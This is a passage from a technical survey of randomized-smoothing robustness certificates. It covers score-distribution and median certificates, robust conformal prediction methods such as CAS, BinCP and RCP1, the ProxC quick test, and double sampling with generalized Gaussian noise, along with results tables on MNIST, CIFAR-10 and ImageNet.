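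Using the whole distribution of scores gave significantly higher certified accuracy on both data sets, for example at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25. When the aim was only to keep the prediction from changing, a margin cut-off of zero did slightly better than the average score.

Part of such a gain could come from a loose estimate of the mean. To check this on CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues gave the comparison method the sample mean with no allowance for error. No valid lower bound could do better, yet the method's certified accuracy was still mostly below the new method's. The improvement therefore comes mainly from using the shape of the distribution.

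This improvement is over another certificate for averaged scores, however, not over voting. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues objected that this gives no reason to average scores in the first place. Either method can certify the larger radius, depending on the input. On the input that scores 0.9 and 0.6, voting certifies 3.81σ, against 1.68σ for the average. On the earlier input with scores of 1 and 0.49, voting certifies only 0.25σ, against 1.33σ from the distribution of scores.

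The gain over the mean-only bound also disappears as the scores approach 0 and 1, where Theorem 2 reduces to the mean-only formula. The band can then give a smaller certified radius than voting. Even if 100,000 copies all score 1, the band certifies a radius of at most 2.50σ.

A stronger argument for averaging is that it certifies the confidence as well as the prediction. For the input with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, 100,000 copies are enough to guarantee an average score above 0.6 out to 1.16σ. But Kumar and colleagues found that the standard certified radius was only weakly related to the model's confidence. Some CIFAR-10 images had scores above 0.7 but radii below 0.2, and some ImageNet images had scores below 0.1 but radii above 0.9, close to the sampling ceiling of 0.95. With 1,000 classes, a class can win every vote with a very low score. The NeurIPS reviewer thought the plots showed some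 correlation, so the link may be weak rather than absent.

A certified score of 0.8 means that the average of the model's scores stays above 0.8 under any allowed perturbation, not that the prediction has an 80% chance of being right. If the model is overconfident, the certificate preserves that overconfidence. Kumar and colleagues warn that the certificate could then give users a false sense of security.

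### Certifying a median instead of a mean

Many models output a quantity, such as an angle or the position of an object, rather than a class. The mean output over noisy copies of the input is then hard to certify, because a few extreme outputs can move it a long way and the outputs may be unbounded. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed median smoothing, which returns the median output instead.

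The certificate again turns outputs into votes, by checking whether each output falls below a threshold. For any threshold, the Neyman–Pearson bound limits how much a perturbation can change the probability of falling below it. A perturbation of length r can therefore move the median no lower than the percentile Φ(−r/σ) of the original outputs, and no higher than the percentile Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.36, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. For any other percentile p, the limits are Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± r/σ).

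Suppose a detector places one edge of an object at pixel 250 on average in a 500-pixel-wide image, and the position varies normally under the noise with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. For the same perturbation, the mean-only bound guarantees only that the average stays between pixels 37 and 463, because it allows for outputs at the edges of the image, while the median is guaranteed to stay between pixels 243 and 257.

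The two percentiles can be estimated by sorting the outputs. The number of outputs that fall below a given true percentile follows a binomial distribution, which determines how far up or down the sorted list to go for a valid bound. For 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence in each bound, the bounds in this example are roughly the 100th and 1,900th outputs. The method needs no assumption about the range of the outputs, and the exact values beyond these two positions do not affect the bounds.

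For a two-class score, the median is above one half exactly when the winning class has a majority of the votes. Median smoothing therefore reduces to the standard certificate, which is why it can certify a larger radius than the average. The median does not depend on how low the scores fall on the minority of copies.

Chiang and colleagues used the method to certify object detectors. A detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy copy to the next, so one missing box would shift every later box in the list. They sorted the boxes by location and grouped them by label and by region of the image, which keeps most boxes in the same place in the list, and then certified limits on each coordinate separately. A box counted as certified if, for every possible box within those limits, the area of its intersection with the true box was at least half the area of their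 union.

Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. On 5,000 COCO images, the unsmoothed YOLOv3 detector had an average precision of 48.7%. Smoothing reduced this to about 32%, and the certified average precision was 4.2% at radius 0.36. Without a separate network to remove noise first, the certified figure was 0.44%.

The true robustness is probably higher than the certified robustness. An attack within the certified radius reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. However, that attack used five noisy samples to estimate each gradient, so a stronger one might have reduced the share further.

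### Outputs that are not single numbers

A median requires an ordering, which images and sets of boxes do not have. In *Center Smoothing* (2021), Kumar and Goldstein use a distance between outputs instead. Their smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. To certify it, they find a radius R such that the ball of radius R around this centre still contains more than half of the outputs after any allowed perturbation. The new smallest ball has radius at most R and also contains at least half of the outputs, so the two balls overlap and the centre moves by at most 2R.

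Finding the smallest ball can be computationally intractable. Kumar and Goldstein therefore centre the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit to 3R. They estimate R as a percentile of the distances from the centre, with a margin from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The experiments used 10,000 copies to find the centre and usually a million for the certificate.

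One central output can still be a poor summary. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) consider a car that may turn left ahead of another vehicle or wait for it to pass. Averaging the predicted paths gives a path the car would never take. They group the noisy predictions into clusters and smooth each cluster separately. The smoothed model then picks a cluster at random, with probability equal to that cluster's share of the predictions.

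Within each cluster, the method uses a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest values before averaging. This ranges from the mean, when no values are discarded, to the median, when almost half are discarded at each end. The certificate bounds the probability that the output lands in a chosen set of regions, using a Neyman–Pearson bound for the probability of each cluster and region. On driving-simulator data, the predictions were on average 27% closer to the true distribution of paths than those from a single trimmed mean. In a simulated drone task, the method reduced collisions by 90% compared with earlier smoothing. These figures measure the quality of the outputs, not the size of the certified regions.

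### Recent uses in regression, control and language models

The choice between a mean and a percentile now appears in several other fields. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses median smoothing where a model's outputs have no natural limits. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, apply median smoothing to models that rate image quality. Adding noise to the image would change its quality, so they add it to the network's internal features instead. The first and largest part of the network therefore runs only once per image. They use a linear approximation to convert the feature noise into an allowed change to the image. This approximation can fail for perturbations that are not very small, so the resulting radius is an unproven estimate.

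In reinforcement learning, the score is the total reward from one run of a noisy policy. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) runs the policy many times, bounds the distribution of total rewards and shifts it with the formula from Theorem 2 to guarantee an average reward under attack. *CROP* (2021) certifies either the mean or a percentile of the reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also bounds the average using the distribution of rewards. Its proof needs an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because an attacker can choose each perturbation after seeing the earlier steps.

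For regression, a comparison in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) suggests that a percentile-style certificate is not always the best choice. Zhang and Frank tested a trimmed-mean method that relies on one probability, the chance that an output falls within an accepted range. Their own certificates use the mean and variance of the outputs, with or without the gradient of the smoothed model, and assume known limits on the output. They chose the best noise level for each method and certified 100 images per task.

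| Average certified radius | Digit rotation, within 10° | Age from a face, within 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.120 | 0.817 |
| Mean and variance | 0.090 | 1.651 |
| Mean, variance and gradient | 0.210 | 2.152 |

The mean and variance alone doubled the radius on the age task but gave a smaller radius than the trimmed mean on digit rotation. Adding the gradient gave the largest radius on both. The comparison has two weaknesses. The methods offer different kinds of guarantee, because the 90% success rate is a target for the outputs in the trimmed-mean method but the statistical confidence in the others. Zhang and Frank's confidence intervals are also valid only in the limit of many samples. In a separate check on digits with σ = 0.5, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius for 2 of 100 images.

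Certificates for language models have so far made less use of score distributions. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second model to sort each answer into classes such as harmful and harmless, then certifies the majority class. The text-and-image certificate of Delattre and colleagues likewise starts from a Clopper–Pearson bound on a single probability. When the second model returns only a label, the distribution gives no information beyond p_A. Theorem 2 would apply to a graded harmfulness score, but the guarantee would cover the average score rather than the majority label.

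## A test case: prediction sets that stay valid under attack

Certificates based on the whole distribution of scores are hard to compare with certificates based on one probability, because they usually protect different smoothed classifiers. Conformal prediction allows a more direct comparison. It returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and aims for the smallest set that contains the true label with a chosen probability. Researchers have made it robust to attack in three ways, using the mean score, the full distribution of scores or a single thresholded probability. All three versions aim for the same guarantee, so a looser certificate produces larger sets.

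### How conformal prediction works

The method needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the model has not trained on, and a score for how well a label fits an input, such as the model's confidence in that label. Suppose we have 99 calibration images and want 90% coverage, meaning that the prediction set contains the true label 90% of the time. We score each calibration image's true label and use the tenth-lowest score as a threshold. The prediction set for a new image contains every label that scores at or above the threshold.

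If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the true label only when this score is among the lowest ten, so coverage is 90%. This coverage holds for any model and any score, though a poor score makes the sets larger. The 90% is an average over inputs, so coverage can be lower for some classes.

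The argument fails under attack because an altered image no longer comes from the same source as the calibration images. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that an unsmoothed model's coverage on CIFAR-10 fell to almost zero under very small perturbations.

### Bounding the score of an unseen clean image

At prediction time we see only the received image, but we know that the clean one lies within some distance r of it. If we can compute an upper bound on each label's score on the clean image, we can include every label whose bound reaches the threshold. The new set then contains every label in the clean image's set, so coverage is still at least 90%. We can instead account for the attack in advance, by lowering each calibration score to the lowest value an attack could produce and computing the threshold from these lowered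 scores.

Smoothing provides such bounds. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) averages each label's score under Gaussian noise and bounds the average on the clean image using only the average on the received image. If a label averages μ on the received image, it averaged at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ) on the clean one. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, a label that averages 0.30 could have averaged 0.49 on the clean image, so it belongs in the set if the threshold is 0.45.

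This method, called RSCP, treats the average over a finite number of noisy copies as exact. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) showed that this makes the guarantee flawed in practice and added the missing correction. The corrected method often returns trivial sets, which contain every label, according to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024). Yan and colleagues reduced the set sizes by transforming the scores and training the model with prediction sets in mind.

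### Using the full distribution of scores

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, replaced the mean-only bound with the score-level bound of Kumar and colleagues. For their method, CAS, they drew 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

Without a correction for sampling error, CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every radius on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the citation network Cora-ML. The advantage grew with the radius, up to a factor of two or three on ImageNet and Cora-ML. CAS's coverage on unaltered images was also closer to the target, which matters because coverage well above the target is a sign that sets are larger than necessary. With the correction, RSCP's sets on CIFAR-10 grew to almost all ten labels at large radii, while CAS's stayed small on average.

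The correction still made CAS's prediction sets much larger in a related experiment, where the attacker alters the calibration images instead of the test image. When the attacker could move every calibration image by up to 0.25, the average CIFAR-10 set contained 4.5 labels without the correction and 7.3 with it. CAS uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, so even if a label scores almost zero on every sampled copy, the certificate has to allow for a small share of all copies scoring 1.

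CAS avoids part of this problem by computing its worst-case bounds on the calibration images. Only the true label matters there, and its scores are usually more spread out than those of an unlikely label. This also saves time, because CAS doesn't have to compute a certificate for every label of each test image.

The same study also covers attackers who change calibration labels, and defending against them requires no smoothing. Changing two labels on CIFAR-10 reduced the coverage of ordinary prediction sets from 89.7% to 85.9%. A more cautious threshold raised coverage to 90.1%, and the average set grew only from 1.41 labels to 1.62.

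### Replacing the distribution with one threshold

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski then discarded almost all of this information. Their method, BinCP, sets a required share of noisy copies, which is 60% in the image experiments. For each calibration image, it finds the highest score that the true label reaches on at least 60% of the copies. Ordinary conformal calibration turns these values into one threshold τ. A new image's prediction set contains every label that scores at least τ on at least 60% of that image's noisy copies.

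Reaching τ works like a hard vote, so the standard certificate applies. An attack of length r can reduce a share of 60% to no less than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ ).

With σ = 0.25, BinCP lowers the required share from 60% to 23% at r = 0.25 and to 4% at r = 0.5. The lowered share depends only on r, σ and the share chosen initially, so one calculation works for every image, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration image.

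The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 with a coverage target of 90%, σ = 0.25 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. Both include the correction for sampling error.

| Radius | CAS: labels per set | CAS: coverage | BinCP: labels per set | BinCP: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.18 | 96.0% | 1.95 | 95.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.79 | 97.9% | 2.39 | 96.9% |
| 0.37 | 3.87 | 99.1% | 2.86 | 98.1% |
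| 0.50 | 7.82 | 99.9% | 3.48 | 98.9% |

BinCP's sets are smaller than CAS's at every radius, and less than half the size at radius 0.50. With a 95% target, they are already less than half the size at radius 0.25, where CAS averages 6.75 labels and BinCP averages 3.30.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski chose 2,000 copies and a 90% target to favour CAS, whose sets grow quickly with fewer copies. BinCP needs only about 150 copies on CIFAR-10. It also performs better when the smoothing noise differs from the noise used in training. When they used noise of σ = 0.5 to smooth a model trained at σ = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels even at radius 0.06, while BinCP returned 6.8 on average.

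### Why one probability can beat the whole distribution

On ImageNet, CAS and BinCP gave sets of similar size when Zargarbashi and Bojchevski left out the correction for sampling error. With the correction and 2,000 copies, BinCP's sets grew only moderately, but CAS returned all 1,000 labels at a 90% target. The gap narrows with more copies. So BinCP does better mainly because its statistic can be estimated more accurately, not because it contains more information.

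Suppose we allow a total failure rate of 1% for the sampling bounds and divide it equally among 200 calibration images and 10 labels. With 2,000 copies and an observed share of 60%, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 55.6%. This 4.4-point gap moves the boundary of the worst-case half-space by only 0.11σ.

If a calibration image's true label scores 1 on all 2,000 sampled copies, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band at the same confidence still allows 5% of all possible copies to score 0. After a perturbation of 2σ, these zeros could make up 64% of the copies, so the guaranteed average score is only 0.36. A Clopper–Pearson bound would allow 0.5% to score 0 and guarantee an average of 0.72.

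CAS's bound can incur these large losses at extreme score levels. BinCP uses a single level near the middle, where a given error in a probability moves the boundary least.

Yes-or-no data also generally have tighter confidence bounds. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski simulated scores from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The Clopper–Pearson error for the share of scores above 0.6 was smaller with 100 samples than the Bernstein error for the mean with 250. Because these are errors in different quantities, the simulation alone does not prove that the sets will be smaller, but it is consistent with the results on images.

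Conformal prediction suits this simplification unusually well. Any score gives valid coverage, so BinCP can use one that is easy to estimate and certify, as long as it still separates true labels from false ones. A guarantee about the model's average confidence doesn't allow this substitution.

Even a well-placed threshold needs enough samples. At radius 0.25, the lowered requirement would be 23% if the probabilities were known exactly. With the 1% allowance from the example, a label enters the set if it reaches τ on about 16% of 2,000 copies, or on 5 of 150 (about 3%). The sets can still be small because a clearly wrong label seldom reaches τ on any copy.

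At radius 0.75, though, the requirement falls to about 0.2%. A label that fails on all 2,000 copies could have a true share of up to 0.5%, so no label can be ruled out. In an experiment at this radius with a different score function, both CAS and BinCP returned all ten labels.

Some noise schemes avoid sampling error altogether because their probabilities can be computed exactly. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski combined BinCP with one such scheme for attackers limited by the sum of absolute pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, this gave much smaller prediction sets than Gaussian noise at all radii.

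### Prediction sets from a single noisy copy

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, go further and estimate no probability for individual images. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. For 90% coverage under attack, the new target is

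Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ ).

With σ = 0.5, this is 96.3% at r = 0.25 and 98.9% at r = 0.5.

To see why this works, let β be the probability, over the noise, that a given image's true label reaches a fixed threshold. The standard certificate shows that an attack cannot reduce β below Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ). Nobody knows β for a particular image, but conformal prediction guarantees that its average over images is at least the coverage target. The lower bound is convex in β, so its average over images is at least its value at the average β. With the raised target, that value is at least 90%.

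The only probability in this certificate is therefore the coverage, which conformal prediction supplies without repeated sampling, but the resulting bound is pessimistic. If noise never changed whether an image was covered, β would be 1 for some images and 0 for the rest, and an attack could not reduce coverage. RCP1 would still have to raise the target, because it uses only the overall coverage, which could be the same if β were 96.3% for every image.

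The number of calibration images also limits the radius at which RCP1 can give useful sets. With 200 images, any coverage target above 200/201, or 99.5%, forces the method to return every label. For 90% coverage under attack, the radius can therefore be at most 1.30σ, however good the model is.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, RCP1's sets were about as large as those BinCP produced with 64 to 128 copies per image. The time saved is greatest for large models. When a diffusion model removed the noise and a vision transformer then classified the image, RCP1 needed under 3 minutes for 5,000 ImageNet images on one graphics card. BinCP with 128 copies would need almost 6 hours. A user can therefore use a better model, which makes the sets smaller.

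Jeary and colleagues' method also needs only one model run per image, but it uses a layer-by-layer neural network verifier, which requires access to the model's weights. On CIFAR-10, RCP1 gave smaller sets than their method at the very small radii where the verifier works.

RCP1 is faster than BinCP but gives a weaker guarantee. With BinCP, any image that is covered when clean stays covered after every allowed perturbation, apart from the small allowance for sampling error. RCP1 guarantees 90% coverage only on average over fresh noise, so an attacker can break the coverage if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. RCP1's sets also vary more from one noise draw to the next, and Zargarbashi and colleagues do not expect them to match BinCP's when there is enough compute for many copies.

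### Certifying single predictions more cheaply

The same idea can reduce the computation needed to certify an ordinary prediction. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most runs of the standard certificate with a quick test called ProxC. A prediction passes if the model's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a cut-off.

To choose the cut-off, the method runs the standard certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images and notes which ones are not certified. It then picks the lowest cut-off at which the test rarely approves those images. This is an instance of conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other error rates. It guarantees that, under attack, at most 5% of inputs are both approved and given a different prediction from the clean image.

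The calibration limit has to be below 5%, because an attack can raise the approval rate. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. Since 500 calibration images cannot establish a rate below 0.2%, this version cannot approve anything at radius 0.75.

The next table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. The share certified includes wrong predictions, unlike certified accuracy.

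| Radius | Standard certificate: share certified | ProxC: share approved | ProxC: false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

ProxC uses 51 model runs per image instead of 2,000. It takes the majority vote of 50 runs as the label and uses the other run to determine whether to approve it. Running the full certificate on every image that ProxC rejects raises the share approved at radius 0.14 to 72.4%, but it also raises the average to 829 runs per image.

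Taking more noisy samples during calibration extends the test to larger radii. With 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, a version of the test approved 38.9% of images at radius 0.75 for the vision transformer pipeline, compared with 59.8% for the standard certificate. This sampling happens only once, before deployment.

ProxC gives up the guarantee for each individual input, which is a large concession. Its 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs, not of approved ones, so if the test approves 56% of inputs, as many as one approval in eleven could be false. The rate of false approvals can also exceed 5% within a particular class, and the calibration images must resemble the clean inputs that the system will receive. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC where some errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the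 full certificate.

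## Measuring the class probability under a second noise distribution

The certificates in the last few sections query the model only on noisy copies drawn from P. Double sampling, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, draws half of the copies from a second distribution Q. The smoothed classifier still predicts under P, so its predictions and accuracy stay the same. The certificate uses p_A together with q_A, the probability that the base classifier returns the same class on a copy drawn from Q.

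The four-cell example showed that such a measurement can certify a prediction that p_A alone cannot. Finding a useful Q and solving the resulting problem accurately are harder for images because they have thousands of dimensions.

### The problem with two constraints

The problem is to minimise P′(f) subject to P(f) = p_A and Q(f) = q_A, which is the earlier linear program with two constraints. Li and colleagues leave out the runner-up's probability to save samples.

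By the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst-case classifier returns the winning class wherever

p′(z) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z).

Li and colleagues state the dual problem in terms of this classifier. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ must be chosen so that the classifier's probabilities match p_A and q_A, which gives two equations in two unknowns. The guarantee, R(λ₁, λ₂), is the probability that this classifier still returns the winning class after the perturbation.

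Their strong-duality theorem shows that R equals the minimum if the original problem and the two equations both have solutions. When the multipliers solve the equations, the general dual bound equals R, so the minimum cannot be lower than R. The classifier these multipliers define is one of the candidates, so the minimum cannot be higher.

### Why plain Gaussian noise leaves little to measure

Using Gaussian noise for P and a related Gaussian for Q gains almost nothing in high dimensions. An ImageNet image has d = 150,528 values at the usual size, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length close to σ√d ≈ 194. About 90% of the noise vectors have lengths between 193.4 and 194.6.

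Suppose Q is the same Gaussian restricted to noise vectors of length below 194. A network behaves almost identically on noise of length 193.5 and 194.5, so q_A is nearly equal to p_A. The half-space used in the standard certificate also has nearly the same probability under both distributions, because the length of Gaussian noise is independent of its direction. The second measurement therefore barely helps rule out the half-space.

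Restricting Q to lengths below 190 fails for a different reason. P almost never produces noise that short, so a classifier can match any value of q_A without changing its behaviour on the copies that determine the prediction. A full Gaussian with σ = 0.4 has the same problem, since its lengths cluster around 155. An unexpected q_A rules out the half-space in this case, but a classifier that differs from the half-space only on short noise becomes the new worst case, and the radius barely grows. Li and colleagues also found only marginal improvements with plain Gaussian noise.

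They therefore changed P as well. The generalized Gaussian, which Zhang and colleagues had already used for smoothing in 2020, has a density at the noise vector ε proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) exp( −‖ε‖²/(2σ′²) ), where σ′ = σ√( d/(d − 2k) ).

Setting k to zero gives plain Gaussian noise. For any other k, the choice of σ′ keeps the average squared length at σ²d. The factor ‖ε‖^(−2k) gives more weight to short vectors, which offsets most of the growth in volume that pushes high-dimensional noise away from the origin. Relative to their average, the lengths then vary as widely as those of plain Gaussian noise in only d − 2k dimensions.

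Li and colleagues set k to d/2 − 4 for ImageNet, d/2 − 6 for CIFAR-10 and d/2 − 12 for MNIST. For ImageNet, d − 2k is therefore 8, and at σ = 0.5 the middle 90% of noise lengths runs from about 113 to 270. With lengths this varied, a network may well do better on short noise than on long noise, and a second measurement can detect the difference.

### A truncated copy of P

One of their two choices for Q is P restricted to noise vectors of length at most T. Let w be the share of P's noise that is this short. Then

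p_A = w q_A + (1 − w) × (the class's share on longer noise),

so knowing p_A and q_A is the same as knowing how often the class wins on short noise and how often it wins on long noise.

Suppose an ImageNet classifier has p_A = 0.7 under this noise and T is the median length, so w = 0.5. p_A alone gives a certified radius of about 0.48σ. The worst-case classifier for that radius returns the top class about 70% of the time on both short and long noise.

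Now suppose that q_A is 0.95. The classifier then predicts the class on 95% of the short noise vectors and 45% of the long ones. At these dimensions a small perturbation hardly changes the length of a noise vector, so the attacker has to lower the two percentages separately. A perturbation of 0.68σ could reduce them to about 76% and 24%, which average to one half. The certified radius is therefore 0.68σ, about 40% larger than before.

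The radius grows because a shift affects the two groups differently. The attacker needs a large perturbation to lower a share from 95% to 50%, and gains little from lowering a share that is already below 50%.

When Q is a truncated copy of P, it doesn't have to be sampled separately. One could fix T in advance, draw all the noise samples from P and record the length of each. With 100,000 samples and T at the median length, about 50,000 would be short enough to estimate q_A, and all 100,000 would still count toward p_A. Li and colleagues instead drew separate samples from P and Q, as their general method requires.

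They chose T for each image with a simple rule, fitted on 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It sets

w = max( 0.5, 0.2 − 0.08 ln(1 − p_A) ),

with the lower confidence bound in place of p_A. For a bound of 0.7 this gives the median, as in the example, and for 0.999 it gives a ball that contains 75% of the noise. A more elaborate search for T performed about as well but took longer.

### A narrower copy of P

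Their other choice for Q is a generalized Gaussian with the same k and a smaller σ. They used 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 when σ under P was 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, a ratio of 0.8 in each case. This distribution has no sharp cut-off. With the CIFAR-10 settings, and with σ taken from P, the density of Q is about six times that of P for noise of length 0.5σ√d, half that of P at σ√d, and less than 1% of it at 1.5σ√d.

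The truncated copy works better when the base classifier makes almost no mistakes on noise up to some length, which Li and colleagues call the concentration property. q_A can then be close to 1, and the worst-case classifier must return the winning class almost everywhere inside the ball. They found the narrower copy better when the property holds less well. A plausible reason is that if mistakes become more common gradually, no single cut-off separates the reliable region from the unreliable one.

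One test of how real networks behave used an ImageNet model that Salman and colleagues had trained with plain Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. The model classified 89 of 100 test images correctly without noise. Each of these 89 was then tested with 1,000 random noise vectors at each of a series of lengths. For most images, the model was almost always right up to some noise length and almost never right well beyond it.

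Models trained on generalized Gaussian noise showed this pattern less clearly, but it was still more pronounced on ImageNet than on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues therefore used the truncated copy for ImageNet and the narrower copy for the two smaller data sets.

### Computing the certified radius

The algorithm samples from both distributions and computes confidence intervals for p_A and q_A. It then uses binary search to find, to within a small tolerance, the largest radius r at which the guarantee is above one half.

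**Finding the worst pair of probabilities.** The two intervals form a box of possible pairs (p, q), and the guarantee must hold for every pair in it. Let C(p, q) be the minimum of P′(f) when P(f) = p and Q(f) = q. Two properties of C mean that we don't have to check the whole box.

C is convex, for the same reason as with one statistic. If we fix p and leave q free, the problem becomes the ordinary Neyman–Pearson problem with one constraint. As p rises, the worst-case classifier for that problem covers a larger region, so neither the minimum nor the value of q at which it occurs can fall. The same is true with p and q exchanged.

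Li and colleagues use these properties to find the worst pair without computing C at all:

- Take the lower bound on p_A, ignore Q, and compute the probability q* that the resulting worst-case classifier has under Q.
- If q* is above the lower bound on q_A, the worst pair combines the lower bound on p_A with q*, or with the upper bound on q_A if q* is above that too.
- Otherwise, take the lower bound on q_A, ignore P, and compute the corresponding probability p* under P. The worst pair combines the lower bound on q_A with the point in the interval for p_A that is closest to p*.

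If q* falls inside the interval for q_A, the second measurement doesn't help.

In the earlier example, suppose that 50,000 copies from each distribution give observed shares of 70% and 95%. With 99.95% confidence in each bound, the lower bounds are about 0.693 and 0.947. Near the certified radius, q* is about 0.71, well below 0.947. Ignoring P gives p* = 0.47, because the worst classifier then returns the winning class only inside the ball. This value of p* is below the interval for p_A, so the worst pair is the two lower bounds. The certified radius is about 0.66σ, compared with 0.47σ from the standard certificate with all 100,000 copies.

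**Finding the multipliers.** For a truncated copy, the density of Q is p(z)/w inside the ball and zero outside. The worst-case classifier therefore compares p′/p with λ₁ + λ₂/w inside the ball and with λ₁ outside. q_A determines the cut-off inside, and the remaining share of p_A determines the one outside, so two binary searches, one after the other, are enough. In the example with exact probabilities, the cut-offs at the certified radius are about 2.9 inside and 0.78 outside, so λ₂ is about 1.0.

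A narrower copy is positive everywhere, so the two equations no longer separate and the searches have to be nested. For each λ₁ the outer search tries, the inner search finds the λ₂ that reproduces p_A. The outer search then adjusts λ₁ depending on whether the resulting probability under Q is above or below q_A. Li and colleagues proved that at most one pair of multipliers solves the equations for this choice of Q. They proved the same for the truncated copy, except in boundary cases, which need separate treatment but never came up in their experiments.

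Each step of these searches requires the probability of a region in a space with up to 150,528 dimensions. Symmetry reduces this to an integral over one variable. All noise vectors of a given length lie on a sphere, where the rule depends only on the component along the perturbation. This component follows a rescaled beta distribution, whose cumulative probabilities are easy to compute. Averaging the result over the distribution of lengths, which comes from a gamma distribution, gives the probability of the region.

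The earlier dual gives a valid bound for any multipliers, but R is valid only if the multipliers equal the exact solution of the equations or fall below it. Li and colleagues therefore round both multipliers down. Lowering a multiplier never raises R, so rounding down can only make the guarantee more cautious. They also limit the error of each integral to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, allow for it in the searches, and subtract the same margin from R before comparing it with one half. If the integration routine cannot reach this accuracy, the method abstains, which never happened in their tests.

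The extra calculation took about 3 seconds for each ImageNet image and 11 seconds for each MNIST image at σ = 0.5. Sampling an ImageNet image took around 200 seconds, so the total time was close to that of the standard certificate.

The one-variable formulas are generally unavailable for attackers limited by other norms, so Li and colleagues estimate the region probabilities by simulation. They use one set of noise vectors throughout the search, so that random fluctuations don't misdirect it, and a fresh set to check the answer. The simulation needs no further model runs, but its additional chance of error lowers the overall confidence from 99.9% to 99.8%.

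### Gains on three image data sets

Li and colleagues gave each method 100,000 noisy copies per image. The standard certificate used all of them to estimate p_A, while double sampling used 50,000 each for p_A and q_A and split the 0.1% failure rate equally between the two estimates. On ImageNet, if the classifier gave all of the first 50,000 copies the same label, they drew the rest from P too, because a tighter bound on p_A then helped more than measuring q_A.

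The base classifiers were trained in three ways. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy images, Consistency also rewards the model for giving similar outputs on different noisy copies, and SmoothMix adds mixed images designed to reduce overconfidence. All three used generalized Gaussian noise in place of plain Gaussian noise. Using the generalized noise from the start worked poorly, so training began with plain Gaussian noise and k was raised along the way.

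The next table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 test images from each data set, under the standard certificate and under double sampling. Both use generalized Gaussian noise, and each figure is the highest across the three noise levels.

| Data set and training | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian augmentation | 88.4% → 89.8% | 25.5% → 34.1% | 0.9% → 1.2% |
| MNIST, Consistency | 92.3% → 93.5% | 35.6% → 41.9% | 1.9% → 2.8% |
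| MNIST, SmoothMix | 91.9% → 93.4% | 40.2% → 46.2% | 4.9% → 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation | 18.9% → 20.6% | 4.1% → 6.4% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 32.3% → 35.2% | 13.8% → 15.3% | 5.1% → 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothMix | 34.2% → 35.9% | 13.9% → 16.1% | 2.3% → 3.9% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation | 33.2% → 35.3% | 13.7% → 18.7% | 3.6% → 5.7% |
| ImageNet, Consistency | 36.8% → 39.3% | 19.1% → 22.6% | 8.5% → 10.4% |
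| ImageNet, SmoothMix | 24.6% → 26.8% | 10.1% → 12.1% | 4.6% → 5.3% |

Double sampling did at least as well in every row, with modest gains, even though it had only half as many copies for estimating p_A. For ImageNet with Gaussian augmentation, the radius at which 18.7% of the images are certified rises from about 1.7 to 2.0. Li and colleagues also compared the method with certificates that use the gradient of the class probability, and found that double sampling did better at practical sample sizes.

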